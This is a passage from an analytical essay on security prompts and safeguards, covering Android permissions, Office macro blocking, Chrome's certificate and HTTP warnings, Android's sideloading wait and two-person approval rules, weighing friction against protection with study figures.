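Few people read the list of permissions when they installed an app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant. The list appeared after people had already chosen the app, which can't have helped, and they had no way to refuse individual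 permissions.

Android 6.0, released in 2015, let newer apps ask for each sensitive permission, such as access to the camera or the user's location, when they needed it. Users no longer had to make a decision about permissions that Google considered low in risk, such as internet access. The change therefore improved the timing of prompts but weakened the check on low-risk permissions.

Two years later, *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of requests. That is close to the rate for UAC, and neither rate shows much about whether people decided well. But they could refuse the other 16% and keep the app, which the old list had not allowed.

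The drawback is that the first answer usually becomes a standing permission. Somebody who lets a map app use their location to find a restaurant may not want it to do so overnight. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) recorded how apps used sensitive data on 36 people's phones, then asked the owners about particular occasions. The owners would have liked to block more than a third of the requests, but apps made them too often for the phone to ask every time. Later versions of Android added narrower answers, such as "only this time", and began to withdraw permissions from apps that people had stopped using.

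### Apple's weekly reminder

Apple tried to limit screen-recording permission on the Mac by making it expire. A program with this permission can capture passwords, private messages and anything else the user opens, and users may forget they ever granted it. In the summer of 2024, test versions of macOS Sequoia began asking users every week whether each such program should keep its access. Testers also reported seeing the question after restarting their computers.

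Users and developers of screenshot and remote-control programs were furious. Some critics remembered that Apple had mocked Vista's prompts in a 2007 television advertisement. Within weeks, before the finished version came out in September, Apple changed the interval between prompts to a month. In the next update, macOS 15.1, it reduced the prompts again for people who regularly used a program they had already approved.

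Apple's move from weekly to monthly prompts cut the number for each program from 52 a year to 12. The programs had the same access as before, so one that a user had forgotten could now record for up to a month before the next prompt. The change may have been sensible, since a person who uses a screenshot program every day gains very little from a weekly prompt about it. The exemption in 15.1 is easier to defend than the longer interval, because it concentrates the prompts on programs that the user might have forgotten.

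### Notification prompts on websites

Websites can ask for permission to send notifications, which appear on the user's screen even when the site is closed. By 2019, so many sites were asking, often as soon as a page loaded, that the requests themselves had become a nuisance.

Mozilla's *Restricting Notification Permission Prompts in Firefox* (2019) reports that users of its Firefox browser saw 1.45 billion notification prompts in a single month and accepted 23.66 million, or about 1.6%. They clicked "Not Now" on roughly 500 million. By contrast, users accepted about 85% of requests for the camera or microphone, according to figures Mozilla had released earlier that year. People usually see a camera request just after they have tried to start a video call, so they know what it is for.

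From January 2020, Firefox showed a notification prompt only after the user had clicked or pressed a key on the page. Until then, the request appeared only as a small icon in the address bar. This put pressure on developers, as Cross had wanted UAC to do, but it inconvenienced the websites themselves, which now had to give people a reason to click if they wanted subscribers.

A month later, Google began showing quieter prompts in Chrome to people who regularly refused notifications and on sites where few visitors accepted them. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) found in *"Shhh...be quiet!"* that the quieter design reduced unnecessary actions on the prompts by up to 30% and lowered the rate at which people granted permission by less than 5%. In 2022 Google announced a machine learning model that runs on the user's computer and predicts from past answers whether the user is likely to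 refuse a request. If so, Chrome silences the prompt.

When Chrome's model silences a prompt, the site does not get permission unless the user finds the icon and grants it. If the model is wrong, the user misses notifications they wanted but can turn them on later. With automatic elevation in Windows, by contrast, an action that causes no prompt goes ahead. The same happens when a classifier that approves an agent's actions misclassifies a dangerous action as safe.

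Chrome's model has a different weakness because it predicts how the user would answer, not whether the site is dangerous. A fraudulent site that is good at persuading people to click "Allow" could get the same prediction as a site whose notifications people want. The user would then still see the full prompt and have to recognize the fraud without the model's help.

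## Office macros: a protection withdrawn after complaints and then restored

For more than twenty years, criminals infected computers by persuading people to let Microsoft Office run a macro, a small program stored inside a document. People write macros, mostly in a language called VBA, to automate chores such as turning sales figures into a monthly report. But a macro can also download and start other software, so an attacker can email a spreadsheet that looks like an invoice and take over the recipient's computer once its macro runs. The Melissa virus used macros in 1999, and in February 2022 Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, estimated that macros accounted for about a quarter of ransomware break-ins, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

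### From a dialog box to one click

Office 97 displayed a prompt about macros in a dialog box before it opened the document. Later versions opened the document with its macros turned off and displayed the prompt in a bar across the top. From Office 2010, the bar had a single button, "Enable Content".

The bar interrupted people less, since anyone who only wanted to read the document could ignore it. It also left the attacker's document on screen while the user decided whether to enable macros. The email security company Proofpoint explains in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that attackers typically told recipients the content was important and that they had to enable macros to see it. Once the user clicked the button, Office treated the file as a "Trusted Document" and ran its macros without asking again.

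By Herley's reasoning, an accounts clerk who opened files with harmless macros all day had little reason to read the warning bar carefully, because the employer would bear most of the loss from a malicious macro.

Office 2016 added a stricter option that let a company's administrator block macros in files from the internet, leaving employees with no button to enable them. But the security company Sophos pointed out that the setting was off by default.

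### The new default

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block these macros for everyone in the Windows versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio. The block relied on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet, including email attachments. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office runs the macros in a labeled file if the file is in a trusted folder, a trusted publisher has signed them, or the user enabled them before the change. A company can also set its own policy. Otherwise Office blocks them and shows a warning with a "Learn More" button where "Enable Content" used to be.

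Users could still get around the block by saving the file, opening its Properties window, ticking a box marked "Unblock" and reopening the file. This took a little work for someone who knew what the macro did, but an attacker now had to talk a stranger through several steps instead of one click.

### Withdrawn and restored in one month

The block reached users of Office's preview channel on April 12, 2022, and the Current Channel, the default channel for updates, on June 6.

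*The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* (akountourides, 2022), posted to Microsoft's forum on June 30 by the owner of a software business, described the block's effect on clients. Angela Robertson of Microsoft replied the next day that she had passed the feedback to the team. On July 6 she wrote in another thread that "a rollback has started", based on feedback (The Hacker News, 2022). Microsoft had not announced the rollback. A user, Vince Hardwick, had discovered it by accident when he tried to reproduce the block's warning and it didn't appear.

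Hardwick was angry about the reversal. He had been rushing since mid-June to get a digital certificate so that his customers' computers would accept his macros as signed, and Microsoft dropped the requirement just after he had paid. Another commenter was pleased because smaller businesses did not have the staff to deal with the Mark of the Web.

The rollback dismayed security researchers. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it "a terrible idea" and said she had lost count of the campaigns that used macros against civil society. Shane Huntley, who led Google's Threat Analysis Group, wrote that blocking macros would do far more against real threats than all the blog posts about those threats, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns*.

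Their criticism may have hurried Microsoft, but the company seems to have meant to restore the block anyway. On July 7, Microsoft (2022) told administrators that it would update them when it was ready to release the block again. By July 11 it was calling the rollback temporary and promising "additional changes to enhance usability", in a statement that No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) reproduced.

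On July 20 Microsoft said it was resuming the rollout, and the block began to reach the Current Channel again on July 27, still without the one-click button. The only improvement the company described was to its help pages for users and administrators. It had rewritten them to explain, for example, what to do about files on a network share or on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files within a company.

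Some customers may have needed better instructions. If employees opened a file on their own company's server through the server's IP address, Office could treat the server as part of the internet and wrongly block the file's macros. An administrator could prevent this by listing the server as trusted. Microsoft did not say in its notices how many customers had complained, or who they were. Some of the complaints on its forums came from businesses that sent files containing macros to their customers. Those files arrived from the internet, as an attacker's would.

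The rollout to the main business channels finished on January 10, 2023, and Microsoft later extended the block to Publisher and Project. Microsoft kept the block although complaints continued. One person whose company made Excel reports for clients wrote of hearing from them about the problem every day.

### What attackers did instead

Proofpoint counted email campaigns that its researchers had analyzed by hand. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the number with macros in attachments fell by about 66%, while the number with container files (files that hold other files, such as ZIP archives or disk images) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Computer Weekly reported that campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 in the first month to about 21 in the last.

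These counts end before the block returned for good. By June 2022 only preview users and, for a few weeks, Current Channel users had received it, so most of the drop can't have come from Office blocking macros on people's computers. More likely, attackers heard about the block and moved away from macros early.

The attackers' choice of replacement is good evidence for this. When someone downloaded a container, Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on the document inside, so Office would show the old bar with the "Enable Content" button. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracked started using shortcut files after February 2022, and more than half of the 15 that used ISO files, a type of disk image, had started after January.

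The size of the effect is much less certain. One large criminal group, which distributed malware called Emotet, could noticeably change the totals by itself. Microsoft had also announced in October 2021, the month the count starts, that it would block an older kind of Excel macro, so the 66% figure includes responses to both decisions. The July rollback might have provided a small natural experiment, but Proofpoint's figures stop just before it.

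Figures from after the full rollout are a better measure of its effect, and they show that macros had largely stopped being worth the effort for attackers. IBM recorded a 93% year-on-year fall in spam carrying documents with VBA macros in 2023, with almost none after late March.

Infections didn't necessarily fall by anything like 93%, because attackers switched to other methods. The Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, saw a 173% increase from 2021 to 2022 in incidents and malware submissions involving containers, according to *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery*. Other attackers turned to OneNote files or to HTML smuggling, which hides malicious code in a web page attached to an email. Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers were also using PDF attachments from December 2022. Proofpoint later found that attackers were still experimenting and that no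 technique had become the standard replacement. This suggests that the alternatives didn't all work as well as macros and that the block made attackers' work harder, though it doesn't show how many people escaped infection.

Some users may have ended up with less protection than before. In *Timeline for VBA Macros Blocked by Default in Microsoft Office*, Wolfe (2022) supported the policy's aim but suspected that many people would mark their whole Downloads folder as trusted. Office would then run macros in anything they downloaded, without showing even the old warning. He had no figures for how many people did this.

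### Android's one-day wait

Google faced similar objections to a rule about phone apps and made an exception before the rule took effect. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android devices, which include most Android phones sold outside China, would accept only apps registered by developers who had verified their identity. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared this to an airport identity check, since Google would confirm who the developer was without inspecting the app.

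The rule was mainly about sideloading, or installing apps from outside an official store. Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded internet sources than on Google Play, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the malware identity checks would stop. Frey promised a special account for students and hobbyists but offered users no way to accept the risk of an unregistered app.

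Keep Android Open, a campaign against the plan, objected that developers would have to pay Google a fee and hand over government identification. It also argued that people should be able to run any software they chose on phones they had bought.

Google kept its developer verification rule but decided to add a way around it. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2025) wrote that power users had asked for a way to install unverified apps, and that "based on this feedback" Google was building an "advanced flow" for them.

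The difficulty was letting these people through but not the victims of scams. In a common attack in Southeast Asia, a caller claims that the victim's bank account is in danger, tells them to install a "verification app", and coaches them past each warning. The app then steals their banking codes. An ordinary approval prompt is nearly useless against this because the victim wants to install the app.

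Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, set out the steps, and Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, described much the same process that November:

1. The user turns on developer mode and the setting that allows apps from unverified developers.
2. They confirm that nobody is pressuring them to do it.
3. They restart the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection.
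4. They wait 24 hours.
5. They return to the setting, prove their identity with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

An enthusiast has to wait one day, once. The same wait ends a scammer's live phone call and removes the sense of urgency, though a patient scammer could call back the next day. Since people go through the process only once, they have little chance to get used to it. The permission protects them less afterward, particularly if they choose "indefinitely". They still see a warning for each unverified app, but they can dismiss it by tapping "Install anyway", so a scammer who calls two years later only has to persuade them to tap that.

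The new process began to reach phones on August 18, 2026. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reported that it did not apply to ADB, a tool that developers use to install apps from a computer. Simons (2026), in *Take a look*, described users' frustration with the process and a reader poll that showed widespread opposition, but the 24-hour wait was still in place in November.

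According to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026), the verification rule took effect on September 30 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for participating app stores. The original plan was to cover every app installed in those countries from September. Google will start the worldwide rollout in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and extend it to all other sources over several months.

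Registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installs, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), so few people should ever need the exception. Google has also let students and hobbyists share an app on up to 50 devices, up from 20, without showing government identification.

### Early complaints and late benefits

Microsoft heard from a worried business owner within a month of the block reaching the Current Channel. Most of the people the block saved from ransomware would never know it, so they could not tell Microsoft. Evidence that attackers had given up on macros took much longer to collect, and it still doesn't identify anyone who benefited.

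Suppose a block costs 2,000 firms $5,000 each and spares 20 million users an average loss of $2. It prevents $40 million in losses at a cost of $10 million, so it is well worth having. But every one of those firms has a good reason to complain, and hardly any user will write in to defend an average saving of $2, so a vendor that judged the block by the feedback it received would remove it.

The firms' losses are real, and their complaints can reveal faults that the vendor should fix, such as the false alarms over company servers. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of whether the check does more good than harm.

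It helps a protection survive complaints if somebody speaks for the people who benefit from it. Microsoft's announcement in February 2022 quoted three people by name, all Microsoft managers. Security researchers spoke up for the block in July 2022, after Microsoft had withdrawn it. Google had outside support from the start. Frey's announcement quoted Brazil's banking federation and government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, which had reason to care about fraud across a whole country.

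## Browser warnings: a check that grew stronger

In the 2000s, most people who saw a browser's certificate warning clicked past it, and security researchers treated it as a standard example of a prompt that didn't work. Browser makers kept the warning and made it harder to ignore, and in 2026 Google added a new warning to Chrome. Much of the improvement came from showing people fewer warnings or not letting them decide.

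### What a certificate warning means

A browser can load a page over HTTP, which sends everything as plain text, or over HTTPS, which encrypts it. With HTTP, anyone who controls part of the route between the user and the site, such as a café's Wi-Fi owner, an internet provider or a government, can read or alter the page. Encryption alone doesn't solve this, because an attacker could pose as the site and receive the encrypted data. So the site also presents a certificate, a digital proof of identity signed by an organization called a certificate authority. The browser checks that the certificate names the right site, that it is within its validity period, and that a chain of signatures links it to an authority the computer already trusts.

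If a check fails, the browser shows a warning instead of loading the page (an "SSL warning" in older papers, after the protocol that HTTPS first used). Sometimes the cause is an attack. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) mentions Syrian users who saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and Chinese users who saw them during attacks on Google and GitHub. Those incidents weaken Herley's 2009 claim that no certificate warning had ever saved anyone, although they don't show how many people turned back.

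The cause is far more often harmless than malicious. A site's owner forgets to renew a certificate, or a hotel's login page answers in place of the site the guest asked for. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases from an attack. Nobody knows the base rate, but Weinberger and Felt write in *A Week to Remember* (2016) that they believe false alarms are much more common than attacks.

### From the laboratory to the field

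*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine et al., 2009) included a laboratory study of 100 people who saw certificate warnings while looking up information online. On a bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning. On a university library's site, 95% of Firefox 2 users and 100% of Internet Explorer 7 users did. Firefox 3's warning took several steps to dismiss, and 55% of its users continued to the bank's site and 60% to the library's. Some participants found this warning so hard to get past that they asked to switch browsers. Herley cited the study the same year as evidence that users ignore certificate warnings.

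A second team repeated the experiment and again found that most people clicked through, but 46% of its participants said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by counting what people did on their own computers. They collected 25,405,944 warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share statistics. With one exception, the click-through rates were much lower than in the laboratory studies.

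| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox and Chrome both took their malware and phishing warnings from the same Google list of dangerous sites, which had so few false alarms that Akhawe and Felt considered them negligible. The share of people who turned back at these warnings is therefore close to the share of dangerous visits the warnings stopped. It was 91% to 93% in Firefox and 77% to 82% in Chrome, far higher than the 55% that Vance and colleagues later measured for a repeated permission warning on phones. People do heed some warnings in ordinary life, and it probably helps if the warnings are rarely wrong.

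The clickthrough rate for Chrome's malware warnings varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt thought this was because Chrome warned about any page that loaded something from a listed site. If a well-known news site accidentally carried a malicious advertisement, Chrome users saw a warning about a site they trusted, and many may not have believed it. Firefox silently blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page.

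Certificate warnings are harder to judge, because a person who clicks past a false alarm has made the right decision. But 47% of the Chrome users who continued did so within 1.5 seconds, which suggests that many weren't deciding very carefully. Users clicked past the most common error, an untrusted issuer, faster and more often than the others, as one would expect if they had grown used to it. Still, they continued past 81.8% of those warnings and only 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates, so at least some people seem to have read the warning.

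The two browsers' click-through rates were 37 points apart, though the Firefox figure came from only 10,976 warnings, shown to people testing early versions, compared with more than 16 million for Chrome. One possible reason for the gap is that Firefox by default permanently remembered a decision to continue, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%, while in Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

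### Pictures, clicks and a blue button

Another possible reason was that Firefox had a better warning. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested this by showing some Chrome users a near-exact copy of it (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). Over ten days in August 2013, they measured 130,754 warnings across seven designs. The copy lowered the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for a final Firefox pop-up that Chrome couldn't reproduce, they estimated that design explained between a third and half of the gap between the browsers.

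Most of the features the team tried did very little. Psychologists had found that people behave better near pictures of watching eyes, so the team added a picture of a policeman to one warning and a criminal to another. The policeman made no useful difference, and the criminal lowered the rate by 1.4 points. Google's own colors and buttons, which the team had expected to make the warning look too ordinary, had no effect. An extra click also had no effect, since 98% of the people who took the first step past the warning also took the second. By elimination, the team suspected that the text, the layout or the choice of default button mattered.

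Their next experiment separated the warning's text from its design. The old warning explained, in technical language, that the operating system did not trust the issuer of the site's certificate. The new one had the title "Your connection is not private" and a single sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The new design gave the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". Felt, Ainslie and colleagues call this opinionated design because it makes the recommended choice clear even to someone who doesn't read the text.

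They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people did not continue. It was 30.9% with the old warning and 32.1% with the new text in the old design. With the new text and the new design together it was 58.3%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the design, though the experiment couldn't determine how much was due to the blue button and how much to the hidden link. (A yellow background, which the team had thought might help, did five points worse than a gray one.)

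Google released the new warning in August 2014, and adherence among ordinary Chrome users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the gain was not due only to the screen's novelty.

Understanding hardly improved. The team showed survey respondents the text of several browsers' warnings and collected 7,537 answers. One question asked whether ignoring the error while checking your email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 37.7% with Chrome's old text to 49.2% with the new text, about the same as random guessing. Another question asked what a hacker could see if you ignored an error on Facebook. Of the people who read the new text, 75% chose "All of the above", which included their bank statements and the documents on their computer. Only 12% chose the intended answer, photos posted by friends.

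The redesign persuaded people to turn back without giving them a much better idea of why. Whether it succeeded depends partly on how many warnings were false alarms. Suppose one certificate warning in 10,000 concerns a real attack, and people respond to all warnings alike. Out of a million warnings, raising adherence by 25 points would protect 25 more people from an attack and turn about 250,000 more away from safe pages. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings were real, so they could not measure the share of attacks avoided and compare it with the number of people turned away from safe pages.

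Two arguments support the trade. An intercepted email account can harm a dissident much more than a missed page harms anyone else. Visitors who turn back also give the site's owner a reason to fix the certificate, much as Microsoft hoped UAC prompts would shame developers into fixing their programs. But the second argument works only if the owner caused the problem, which was often not the case.

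### Removing the false alarms

Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, analyzed more than 361 million certificate error reports that Google's engineers had collected from a single year. The reports came from Chrome users who had agreed to send them. The researchers' software could identify a cause for about 63% of the errors. Half of those errors were caused by the site and half by the user's own computer or network.

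On Windows, the most common cause was a wrong clock, which accounted for 33.5% of reports. If a computer's clock is two months slow, the browser rejects a certificate issued last week because its start date appears to be in the future. On Android, the most common cause was missing intermediate certificates, at 35.8%. Sites are supposed to send the intermediate certificates that connect their own certificate to a trusted authority, but many sent only their own. Windows and Macs fetched the missing ones automatically but Android didn't, so the same site worked on a laptop and produced a warning on a phone.

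Antivirus programs caused some false alarms too, because many intercept encrypted traffic to inspect it. A bug in one, Avast, produced roughly 1.5 million warnings a week until Google reported it and the company fixed it. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose own errors generated the most reports. Acer and colleagues found this alarming, since it taught people to click through warnings on sites where they pay their taxes. They contacted three governments, and the US government corrected several dozen sites.

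The team built four fixes into Chrome and expected them to replace about 25% of certificate warnings. Some users still saw a message, but it addressed the actual problem. A guest on hotel Wi-Fi, for example, might see a request to log in to the network instead of a warning about attackers. This is better than persuasion because the user loses no protection, the site loses no visitors, and real attacks make up a larger share of the remaining warnings.

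Chrome also began repeating warnings less often. Until 2015 it kept a user's decision to continue only until the browser restarted, a rule its engineers had chosen because it was easy to program. Weinberger and Felt tested longer periods on 1.6 million warnings. Keeping the decision for a week raised adherence from 56% to 70%, and keeping it for three months raised adherence to 75%. But what they called the regret rate, the share of cases in which someone who had once continued past a warning turned back when it reappeared, also rose, from 16% to 21% with the one-week rule and 26% with the three-month rule. Google chose the one-week rule. Chrome also cancels the permission as soon as it receives a valid certificate for the site, so permission given by mistake on a hostile network needn't last after the user leaves that network.

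In the weeks after Chrome 45 introduced the rule, adherence reached 72%, compared with about 30% in 2013. This increase doesn't show that users became more than twice as careful, because a browser that remembers decisions will record a higher adherence rate even if nobody changes their behavior. As the example of the woman with two faulty sites shows, the repeated click-throughs disappear from the count. The redesign changed how people responded to warnings, while the new memory mostly reduced how often they saw them, which is probably good in itself.

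### Letting the site refuse

The strongest protection, HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), leaves the user no choice. A site turns it on by sending an extra line of instructions with its pages, which tells browsers to connect to the site only over HTTPS. From then on, the browser won't fall back to HTTP for that site, and if the certificate fails a check, the warning has no link to continue. A browser doesn't receive the instruction until its first visit, so Chrome also comes with a built-in list of sites whose owners have asked for this treatment.

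By 2013 that list covered Google, PayPal and Twitter, among others. Together with pinning, a related feature that ties a site to particular certificates, it meant that users could not override 20% of the certificate warnings Chrome displayed. In Firefox, which had few such sites built in, the figure was 1%. (Akhawe and Felt calculated that this alone might explain up to 15 points of the gap between the browsers, since Chrome's users had no chance to turn back voluntarily from the sites they cared about most.)

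HSTS moves the decision about whether to proceed past a certificate error from the user to the site, which is better placed to make it. A user who sees an error on PayPal can't tell whether PayPal has made a mistake, but PayPal can promise in advance that it won't. A bad certificate then very likely means an attack or a fault on the user's side. If the site does let its certificate lapse, every visitor is locked out until somebody renews it. That gives administrators a strong reason to be careful, but it also deters some sites from adopting HSTS. False alarms still happen, since a user whose clock is wrong can't reach the site until she corrects it.

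### Asking before HTTP

None of this helped with sites that had no HTTPS. Chrome had labeled them "Not secure" in the address bar, but the label appeared only after the page had loaded, when an attacker could already have read or altered the traffic. Users also don't see the label when an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS one. Thompson, Acer and colleagues point out in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that an attacker needs only one such unprotected step.

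Google had offered an optional stricter mode since 2022. In this mode Chrome tries HTTPS first, and if that fails, it asks the user before connecting over HTTP. The user can go back or continue to the site. In October 2025 Google announced that it would make this mode the default for public sites a year later.

In 2015, a prompt before every HTTP page would have interrupted most browsing in Chrome, because only 30% to 45% of the pages people opened used HTTPS. By about 2020 that share had levelled off at between 95% and 99%. Even then, Thompson and colleagues judged that warning about every remaining HTTP page would be "quite disruptive", and they cut the number of prompts in two ways.

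The first was to exempt private addresses, such as those people use to set up a home router or reach a company's internal pages. These accounted for most of the remaining HTTP traffic. Without them, the HTTPS share rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Trusted certificates are hard to get for private addresses because the same address can belong to a different machine on every network. An attacker also has to be on the local network to exploit one, so the exemption is reasonable, though it carries some risk.

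Chrome also doesn't repeat the question for sites a person visits regularly. According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, a guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser stores the answer for 15 days and restarts that period at each visit.

Google then tried the setting on a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Google also contacted the businesses responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many of them used HTTP only for redirects and had never noticed. The company planned to turn on the warning in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection against dangerous sites, six months before everyone else.

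DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced on October 21, in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, that the warnings were on by default for all users. The first results were better than expected from the trial. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no HTTP warning in a given week, fewer than 1% saw three or more, and warnings were even rarer on phones.

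These figures measure friction, not how many people turned back or how many attacks the warning prevented. Attacks on any particular HTTP connection are presumably rare, so although the warning is accurate in that the connection is unprotected, the share of warnings that coincide with an actual attack may be no higher than it was for the old certificate warnings. So far, Google has succeeded in making the prompt uncommon enough that people have little opportunity to get used to it.

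Neither Pogorelec nor Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, reported complaints, but both wrote within about a day of the announcement. Complaints about the macro block took a few weeks to reach Microsoft. If Chrome's change draws complaints, they will probably come from the owners of old sites whose visitors now see a warning. Those owners can fix the problem more easily than the people who sold Excel macros could, since a certificate for a public website is free and Google gave them a year's notice. An owner may still be puzzled by a warning on a site that already has HTTPS. According to Chromium's guide, this happens if any redirect on the way to the site lacks HTTPS, and several such redirects can produce several warnings in a row.

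### What browsers gave up

Browser warnings that stop a page from loading show that a vendor can resist the pressure to remove checks. But browsers have weakened or withdrawn most of the less intrusive signals they used to rely on.

The padlock in the address bar was the most familiar security indicator. Akhawe and Felt describe an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants looked at it while browsing normally. Some sites paid for "extended validation" certificates, which required a stricter identity check and which browsers marked with a special indicator. In one experiment, this indicator didn't help people recognize phishing sites, and in another it had no effect on their decisions. Chrome moved the extended validation indicator out of the address bar in 2019 and replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023.

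Users lost little when browsers removed indicators such as the padlock. The padlock meant only that the connection was secure, and phishing sites can have valid certificates, so it misled anyone who took it as a sign that a site was honest. It was also never a safety confirmation, because it didn't require a response or prevent users from continuing. Removing pinning was closer to a real loss. In 2019, Chrome dropped the version of pinning that sites could set for themselves, because few had adopted it and a site that lost its keys could shut out visitors for months.

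Felt's slides, *Improving SSL warnings*, set three goals for certificate warnings: they should appear only when the user is under attack, users should understand them, and users should follow their advice. Chrome has done well at getting users to follow the advice. It made progress on limiting warnings to real attacks by finding the causes of false alarms, though in 2017 it still showed hundreds of millions of spurious warnings a month. It had achieved very little on comprehension when Felt and colleagues measured it.

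The HTTP warning has its own weaknesses, mostly caused by the concessions that made it tolerable. Each visit renews the 15-day permission, so a person who opens an HTTP site every week may see the warning once and never again. The permission also applies to the site regardless of the network, so a decision made at home presumably still holds on an airport's Wi-Fi, where an attack is more likely.

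People can also switch to another browser. Safari, Firefox and Edge have similar warnings, but when Chromium wrote its guide they were all optional.

The new warning is on by default, but users can turn it off. Oberoi says the switch is under "Privacy and security" in Chrome's settings and adds that there is no good reason to use it. An employer can lock the setting on, exempt particular sites or disable the warning for the whole company. For everyone else, the switch requires no password or waiting period, unlike Android's new process for unverified apps. Someone who is tired of the warning on one old website can turn it off for all public sites. Chrome also keeps the warning off for anyone who had set it to "off" before the default changed.

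## Two-person rules: when the second person is removed

Someone answering a browser warning wants to see the page, and someone answering a macro warning wants to open the document. A two-person rule brings in someone with less of a stake in going ahead. Banks have such rules for large payments, and software companies have them for code changes. The EU AI Act requires one for certain biometric identifications.

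The main benefit of a two-person rule is that a colleague who checks the action independently may notice what the first person missed. People also tend to take more care when someone will see what they do. The delay can help too, because it gives the first person a chance to think again. But the rule takes up a second person's time, and work stops whenever that person is busy.

### How much a second reviewer adds

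Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of what got past the first, so the pair misses 4%. If each relies on the other, or the same thing fools them both, they may miss the same actions, and the pair then misses up to 20%, no better than one reviewer. Most real pairs presumably fall in between. For example, if the second reviewer misses half of what got past the first, the pair misses 10%.

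The 20% ceiling assumes that neither reviewer becomes less careful because the other is there. If both relax until each misses half the problems, the pair misses 25% even when their errors are independent, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone.

False alarms add up too. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of safe actions, independently of the other, the pair refuses 9.75% of them.

### Three approvers at Citibank

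In August 2020 Citibank was handling payments on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Three people had approved the payment: a contractor in India who entered it, a second contractor who checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware who gave the final approval.

Judge Jesse Furman described how this happened in his February 2021 decision on the bank's lawsuit to get the money back. The loan software could make the interest payment only by processing it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, the staff had to direct it to an internal account by filling in three fields. They filled in only one, and all three people believed that this was enough. The checker emailed the manager that the principal was going to the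 internal account, and the manager repeated this in reply.

The software did warn that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. Some money was supposed to leave, so the warning would also have been true of the correct payment.

Three independent reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss 0.8%. At Citibank, the second and third reviewers shared the first one's misunderstanding, so they added almost no protection. A reviewer who separately calculated how much cash should go out that day and compared it with the total would probably have caught the error. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the bank won the right to recover it only on appeal, in 2022.

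### Uber's second operator

Uber used to put two people in each of its self-driving test cars. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and made notes on anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person.

Uber gave two reasons for the change to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the fatal crash five months later. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that Uber wanted to run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made the tagging simple enough for the driver to do alone. Neither reason was an operator's complaint about friction. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, still used two people.

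On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An Uber test car under software control was approaching at about 45 miles per hour.

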